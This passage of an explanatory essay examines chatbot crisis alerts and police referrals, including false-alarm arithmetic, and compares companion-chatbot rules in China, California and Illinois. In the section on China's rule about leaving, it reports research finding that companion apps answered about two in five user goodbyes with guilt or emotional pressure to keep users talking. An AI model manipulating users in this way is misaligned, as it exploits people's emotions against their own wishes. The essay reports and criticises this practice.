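| 0.1% | 1,350 | about 999 | 57% |

Catching more of the people at risk would hardly improve the share of alerts that are right. Even if the detector that wrongly flags 1% of other users caught all 1,500 people at risk, about 13% of its alerts would be right. Wrongly flagging fewer of the other users helps much more, because there are so many of them.

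Human review is one way to do this. Suppose reviewers look at the 11,335 alerts, dismiss nine in ten of the false ones and keep nine in ten of the correct ones. That leaves 1,215 correct alerts and about 999 false ones, so 55% of the remaining alerts are correct. But the reviewers have also dismissed 135 alerts about people who were in danger. Nine in ten may also be optimistic, since reviewers are reading the same words that the detector misclassified.

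Planned violence is probably much rarer than suicidal intent, so false alarms are a bigger problem for police referrals. If ten users in a million were planning an attack, and a detector caught nine of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, fewer than 1% of the users it flagged would be planning an attack. The accuracy of referrals would depend almost entirely on the reviewers who check the flags.

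Companies do not publish the rates needed to replace these invented numbers. OpenAI has published the 0.15% estimate, but not how many people at risk its alert system misses, how many others it wrongly flags, or how many of its alerts are correct. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports about child exploitation. It gives no count of alerts to parents or trusted contacts. Anthropic's report on government requests leaves out the referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

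OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users a year earlier, so that is roughly one referral for every four million users, and OpenAI is clearly not reporting everyone who writes something violent. But Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country or outcome. OpenAI has promised a safety report with "relevant data" every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

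### A life saved

The strongest argument for alerts is that a death is irreversible, unlike an unnecessary phone call. In the example where 12% of alerts are right, there are 7.4 false alarms for every correct alert. By Horvitz's formula, sending alerts then does more good than harm if a correct alert does, on average, more than 7.4 times as much good as a false one does harm. If only one correct alert in a hundred prevented a death, there would be about 740 false alarms for each life saved. Many people would accept that if each false alarm meant only an awkward call from a sister.

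It is less certain whether alerts save lives. OpenAI points to expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, but that does not establish that a message to a contact will help. In the closest trial, published in 2001, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom studied 843 patients who had declined further treatment after a hospital stay for depression or suicidal feelings. Those randomly assigned to receive short, friendly letters were less likely to die by suicide over the next two years. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results. The letters also came regularly from staff, whereas a trusted contact gets one sudden alert.

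The most persuasive case for police referrals is that of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old man in Florida. After a breakup in March 2026, he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a car park, shooting her if she rejected him and then killing himself, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). OpenAI told the FBI. When local police visited the woman, she had screenshots of the harassing and threatening messages he had sent her (凤凰网, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026). In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

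Zhou's lawyer says he owned no guns, though Zhou had told ChatGPT he had bought several. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked the woman, but she was afraid of him and he was already harassing her, so the referral did some good either way. The referral was also slow. The local sheriff's office received his messages only in May, and if he made the threat in March, as 박 reports, his own deadline had passed weeks before.

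### The harm of a police visit

By the same reasoning, the case for police alerts is much weaker. If ten users in a million are planning violence and reviewers filter out nobody, there are about 111 false alarms for every correct one, and each could bring officers to the home of someone who has done nothing. *The Washington Post*, which has counted fatal shootings by American police since 2015, found signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. That figure does not measure the risk of any single visit, and the great majority of visits end without violence. But people who write alarming things to a chatbot are more likely than most to be in a mental health crisis when officers arrive.

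Crisis lines have long had to make the same choice, and they treat sending help uninvited as a last resort. Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied 491 calls to an American suicide line in which the counsellor believed the caller was at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in about three quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. A counsellor can ask what the caller means, whereas OpenAI describes its reviewers as assessing conversations, not talking to the user.

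### People who stop confiding

False alarms harm the people they concern, but a policy of alerts can also affect users who are never flagged. Some will say less if they expect a company to pass on what they type. Samaritans listed this concern among its reasons for suspending Radar, but the app closed too soon for anyone to find out whether people had censored themselves.

Better evidence comes from medicine. In a 1997 experiment, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 American teenagers listen to a recorded visit to a doctor. When the doctor promised confidentiality, about 47% said they would be willing to discuss sensitive matters such as drugs or their mental health, compared with 39% when he did not mention it. When he promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would return for another visit, compared with 62% when he explained that he would have to break it in some circumstances. ChatGPT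 users who have read the policy have also been told that confidentiality has limits.

These answers were about an imaginary doctor, and people who say they would stay away may still come when they need help. In 2014, Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in American states before and after they required therapists to warn potential victims of violent patients. He estimated that the requirement raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients stopped talking about their plans or therapists stopped treating them. The estimate is uncertain because states also differ in many other ways, which can change over the same years.

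This objection applies much less to Trusted Contact than to police referrals. A user who worries about the alerts can leave the feature off and keep confiding in ChatGPT, but she can't opt out of a police referral except by limiting what she types. OpenAI could test the effect of Trusted Contact fairly easily by inviting a random half of adult users to set it up. It could then compare the two halves, including the invited users who declined, to see whether the invited half wrote less about their troubles or asked people for help more often.

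## Laws that require intervention and laws that forbid AI therapy

ChatGPT users can choose whether to name a trusted contact. Since 15 July 2026, China has required people who sign up for a companion chatbot to give their age and a guardian or emergency contact, whom the provider must reach in a crisis. In 2025, California passed a law that deals mainly with suicide and minors, and Illinois passed one that forbids companies to offer AI therapy.

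### China's draft and final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China released its draft rules on 27 December 2025 for any product that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the rules' effect would depend on whether this description covered only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots.

The final Interim Measures followed on 10 April 2026. According to a full translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they apply only to services with *ongoing* emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering, and tools for work, study or research, unless these involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as the main targets.

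| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Provider assesses users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervenes in extreme cases | Provider must be able to warn of excessive dependence; if it notices signs, it reminds the user that the replies come from an AI |
| Time | After two hours without a break, a reminder to pause | For every two hours without a break, a reminder to watch the time |
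| Suicidal crisis | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Provider offers help and contacts the guardian or emergency contact; no human takeover |
| Who must name a contact | Minors and older people | Users of any age |
| Leaving | Companion services must stop when the user asks | All covered services must stop, and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there |
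| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 |

The final text also bans flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.

The rule on leaving addresses a practice that Julian De Freitas and colleagues documented in 2025. They examined 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps and found that the apps answered about two in five with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint about something the user would miss. In experiments, these tactics made people send many more messages after saying goodbye.

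### Companies removed more than they had to

The Measures ban virtual partners only for minors. Yet on 15 July Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down the features that let users build their own AI characters. Tencent's Yuanbao had done the same two weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* lists virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, copies of pop idols and "unlicensed digital therapists" among the most popular characters.

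ByteDance and Alibaba, which own Doubao and Qwen, blamed uncertainty about the rules for their decision to end human-like agent features, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. A $30,000 fine would be small for either company, but regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a service to close. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March, so giving up one feature was probably a small sacrifice to protect the rest of the app.

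Users had ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye. Other users tried to bring their companions back by loading their chat histories into different apps. The Measures make this easier than the draft would have, because they entitle users to copy their records as well as delete them.

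ByteDance also directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app it owns, and Just Security reports that smaller apps kept running. Someone who depended on an AI partner could therefore move to another, even at the same company. The closures removed a product from two very popular apps, but they are not evidence that anybody became less dependent.

### California's rules on companion chatbots

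The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers. The definition probably covers ChatGPT because it has a memory and many people confide in it, even though it is not sold as a companion.

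The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It may run the chatbot only if it has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and it must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

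From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without information that identifies users. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The number could rise because more users were in distress, because the chatbot had more users, or because the operator had set its filter to react to milder remarks. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have or how many people contacted the crisis line, so readers will struggle to tell why the number rose.

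Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses and $1,000 per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because the claims could become large.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required independent audits. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it. The enacted text contains neither measure, so it has almost no provisions on dependence among adults.

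On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further bill, SB 1119, which creates "Adam's Law". According to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), the law is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, and OpenAI publicly supported it. The law replaces the earlier rules for minors, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. By default, children will be able to use companion chatbots for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Operators must either establish every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

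### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, regulates therapy services rather than a type of chatbot. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

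Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing, and to prepare notes and records, look for trends in anonymised data, and find outside resources for a client. They remain responsible for everything it produces, and they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

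The state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

It is unclear how these provisions apply to a general-purpose chatbot that gives advice. OpenAI does not advertise ChatGPT as therapy, and a page of advice about sleep after a bereavement looks much like self-help material. But the ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, and a long conversation meant to make someone less depressed could count as a service to improve their mental health. The argument that ChatGPT provides therapy is stronger if it agrees to act as a user's therapist.

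Companies that had used the word "therapy" reacted first. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the therapy app Ash had stopped serving people in Illinois. In a message to those users, the company complained that the law banned apps like Ash but left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Another app, Earkick, changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The new description may stop some people from mistaking the chatbot for a clinician, but it does not by itself make conversations safer.

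No fine or court judgment under any of the three laws appears to be public. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots. Just Security reports that nearly a year later, the orders had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a boy's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling may matter to the American laws because a company that challenged California's or Illinois's law on free-speech grounds would probably have to argue that chatbot output is protected.

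### Three hours a night about a divorce

Suppose Martin, who is 45, talks to a chatbot about his divorce from nine until midnight every night. He knows it is an AI. The table shows what each law would require the provider to do.

| Situation | China | California, SB 243 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| He talks for three hours | Reminds him of the time after two | Nothing, because he is an adult | Nothing |
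| He seems unable to do without the chatbot | Reminds him that it is an AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| He mentions thoughts of suicide | Calms him and encourages him to seek help if he seems extremely upset; contacts someone if his life is clearly in danger | Refers him to a crisis line | Nothing specific |
| He wants to stop | Must let him go at once | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| The company calls the chatbot a therapist | Must also follow the health authorities' rules | Nothing specific | May not offer it |

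This assumes that China's Measures cover his chatbot. They would if he used a companion app, but he may have opened a general assistant for help with a letter to his solicitor and then kept talking to it. His conversations are ongoing and emotional, although the product was not designed for them. Just Security gives the example of a writing assistant that becomes a confidant, and finds no clear way to classify it under the rules.

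The Measures also don't define excessive dependence, so it's unclear whether Martin would have to be unable to stop, or whether spending his evenings this way for one bad winter would be enough. In a Chinese social-science journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for unclear concepts and for identifying vulnerable people by too narrow a standard. They want regulators to take mental condition into account. That could protect Martin more than his age does, but the provider would have to find out his mental condition.

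If he registered before the separation, his emergency contact may still be his wife. The Measures don't specify how much the provider should tell her.

The duty to alert someone also applies when a user is clearly facing, or has already suffered, a serious loss of property. The rule is presumably meant to protect fraud victims, but read literally it could apply to Martin when he types that he is about to lose the house. A sensible provider would not ring his wife, but it would have to rely on its own judgement rather than the wording.

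In California, Martin's treatment may soon depend on whether his chatbot's operator checks users' ages. If the operator treated everyone as a child under Adam's Law, the chatbot would stop after an hour, and Martin would lose his third hour altogether until the operator knew he was an adult. Adam's Law would then limit him more strictly than China's law on dependence does.

In Illinois, a person can keep talking to ChatGPT. If they also see a therapist, the therapist can use AI to write up notes but cannot give them a chatbot for therapeutic conversations between sessions.

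### Do timed reminders help?

The rules in China and California are both based on the assumption that a reminder will make people stop, or at least think about stopping. Nobody seems to have published a trial of timed reminders in a companion chatbot. The nearest evidence, from gambling and social media, suggests that reminders have a small effect.

In a study published in 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths looked at a message that appeared on an online slot machine after 1,000 games in a row. About 0.7% of sessions ended straight after a plain message, compared with 1.4% after a revised message with information on how unusual such long sessions were and corrections of common false beliefs about gambling.

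TikTok's own figures are similar. When it tested its time-limit tool for teenagers, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, NPR reported, citing documents that became public in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024.

A stronger interruption may work better. In 2023 David Grüning and colleagues published a study of an app that makes people wait a few seconds before a social-media app opens and then offers them the chance to turn back. Users turned back about a third of the time. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the wait and the offer to turn back each helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not. The people in the first part of the study had installed the app because they wanted to use social media less, so it may work less well for people who don't want to.

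Reminders under the two laws are more like the message than the wait, because Martin can dismiss a pop-up at eleven o'clock and finish his sentence. If he were 17, SB 243's three-hour reminder could appear just as he was saying goodnight.

Hard limits don't automatically work either. David Zendle and colleagues analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common after China restricted minors' playing time in 2019. Their data covered players in general, so they could have missed a change among children, and many children may have played on adults' accounts.

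People also probably don't need reminding that a chatbot isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that most users already know this, and that some confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip. They warned that the reminder could deepen a lonely person's distress. Their article didn't test this in a trial, but lawmakers could have had the risk tested before requiring reminders.

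The best argument for timed reminders is that they cost little, and even a 1% effect would be welcome if they did no harm. A provider could test their effects by randomly varying when the reminder appears and then asking people how they slept. In China, a provider could still vary the wording but could not legally leave a comparison group without any reminder after two hours.

### Detecting dependence means reading the conversation

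A provider can tell without reading Martin's messages that he has been talking for two hours. But hours of use are a poor guide to dependence, so the provider has to examine what he writes to decide whether he is excessively dependent. His messages describe his finances, his drinking and his wife's affair. His wife has not agreed to his sharing this or to the provider examining it, and she may not know that the conversations exist.

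The Chinese regulators dropped the explicit duty to assess users' emotions and dependence, which seems to make the rules less intrusive, but a cautious provider will probably still monitor everyone. The final text requires a reminder only when the provider *notices* signs of dependence. A company that never looked for signs might argue that it noticed none, but this defence would be weak because the Measures also require providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence and to identify users' safety risks promptly.

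Martin's privacy depends less on whether software reads his messages than on what the company keeps. The chatbot already processes every word in order to answer, and companies scan conversations for signs of suicide or violence. But a stored label such as "emotionally dependent" is short and easy to search for or misunderstand. If he and his wife disagree about custody of their children, her lawyer might seek it as evidence. Altman said in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection that conversations with a therapist have.

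Unless other laws provide otherwise, China's Measures forbid providers to pass conversations to third parties without consent, or to train models on sensitive conversations without separate consent. The safety assessments that large providers file with regulators cover the number of users, their ages and their hours of use, but the Measures don't require them to include individual transcripts. Providers must also keep logs, however, so users have to trust both the company and the authorities that can demand its records.

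China requires companion apps to be able to detect when a user becomes too dependent on them. Illinois, by contrast, forbids therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental state, even if the therapist has treated the client for years and would check the result.

A provider could intrude less by asking users directly about dependence instead of analysing their messages. Once a month, the chatbot might ask Martin whether he has tried to use it less and couldn't. Some people would deny a problem, as they do on any questionnaire, but they would at least know what the company was trying to find out. The company could leave the answer on Martin's phone and use it only to offer him a limit that he sets himself.

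### People who have no other help

Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer whom Fu interviewed, objects that not everyone has people to turn to. When she moved to Chengdu for her first job, she knew nobody her own age there and talked to an AI. By her account, she relied on it without becoming very attached, and it helped her through a difficult few months. This is one person's testimony, but many people are in her position, and a rule aimed at preventing dependence can easily take away the help they get.

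In Illinois, the objection is strongest for people who can't find or afford a therapist. By federal estimates, more than 120 million Americans lived in areas with too few mental-health professionals in 2024. The Act does not increase the number of therapists, and it does not exempt chatbots that have performed well in a trial. A company could not offer Therabot as therapy to the public in Illinois, although people who used it improved more than people on a waiting list.

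It is less clear what Martin would lose, because he could still use ChatGPT. In the small trial by Kuta and colleagues, a purpose-built therapy chatbot did not do detectably better than ChatGPT. But clinicians supervised Therabot in its trial, so the ban could push people from a supervised chatbot to an unsupervised one that is about as comforting. Women in Mexico with access to Mindsurf became more likely to see a therapist, so if that result applies elsewhere, the ban could also remove a route to human help.

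The ban's defenders reasonably reply that most apps that promised therapy had nothing like Therabot's five years of development, and that a person in distress can't tell them apart in an app store. A licensed therapist has trained, owes the client confidentiality and can lose the right to practise, while no one at a chatbot company is answerable to Martin in that way.

This is a good reason to stop companies from calling an untested product a therapist, but that doesn't require banning tested ones. Utah passed a milder law in 2025, which allows mental-health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are AI, and restricts what companies may do with users' information. Illinois could set stricter rules than Utah and still permit a chatbot that had succeeded in a randomised trial, provided it was used only for the conditions tested and clinicians watched for emergencies. Therabot might qualify,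 at least for depression and anxiety, but most of the apps that Illinois is worried about would not.
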